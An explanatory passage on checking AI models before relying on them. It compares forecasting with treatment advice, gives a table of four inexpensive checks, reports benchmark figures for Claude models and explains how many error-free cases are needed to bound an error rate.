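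A good forecast doesn't require a causal model, because a barometer reading can predict a storm without causing it. It may not require much independent judgement either when a market price is available. *The copier line* examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench who had access to a market price, and found that 442 did worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. A forecaster may well use causal knowledge, for instance to judge how a new law will affect an election, but we can't tell this from the score. Questions about what would happen under each of two policies would be a better test, though usually only one policy will come into force, so only one of the answers can be checked.

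Users can catch many errors in forecasts and physics calculations without knowing how the model reached its answer, because a wrong forecast becomes obvious when the event happens and a physicist can often check a calculation by another method. Errors in treatment advice are harder to catch because a doctor sees only what happened after the treatment she chose. If a model recommends a useless drug mainly to patients who would recover anyway, its record will look excellent. Feedback can't correct this kind of error unless it comes from a trial or another sound comparison, so whether the model's advice rests on the right causes matters more in treatment than in forecasting or physics.

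### Checks before relying on a model

Someone deciding whether to use a model can run four inexpensive checks on cases from their own work:

| Check | What a reliable model does | How the check can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Change a decisive fact | Changes its answer | The new fact may be too weak to matter |
| Remove necessary information | Asks for it or declines to answer | A model that always declines will pass |
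| Rename the variables | Keeps its answer | A model that ignores the data will pass |
| Compare with a simple baseline | Clearly beats it | The baseline may suit only this mix of cases |

The checks work best together. In the drink experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have passed a renaming check because it gave the same answer for "HealthPlus" and "UltraSugar", but reversing the data exposed the problem. An expert should confirm beforehand that each changed fact is decisive. Names should stay when they carry information the model needs, such as which drug a patient takes.

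Benchmarks need to mix unanswerable questions with questions that the record can answer. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was given only the last visit in ClinTraceBench, it correctly declined 99 per cent of the unanswerable questions but found only 13 per cent of the test results it was asked for.

A baseline can be as simple as always giving the most common answer. On ClinTraceBench's questions about contradictions, that baseline would have been right 92 per cent of the time, and no model did better under any condition. For treatment advice, a suitable baseline might be the current guideline or a short risk score that doctors already use.

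The checks should cover the whole system, including any search tool or summary between the record and the model, and users should repeat them after each update. They also need enough cases to detect uncommon errors. If a model passes 50 independent checks without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, because a model with that error rate would pass all 50 about 5 per cent of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out an error rate of 1 per cent with the same 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 cases without an error.
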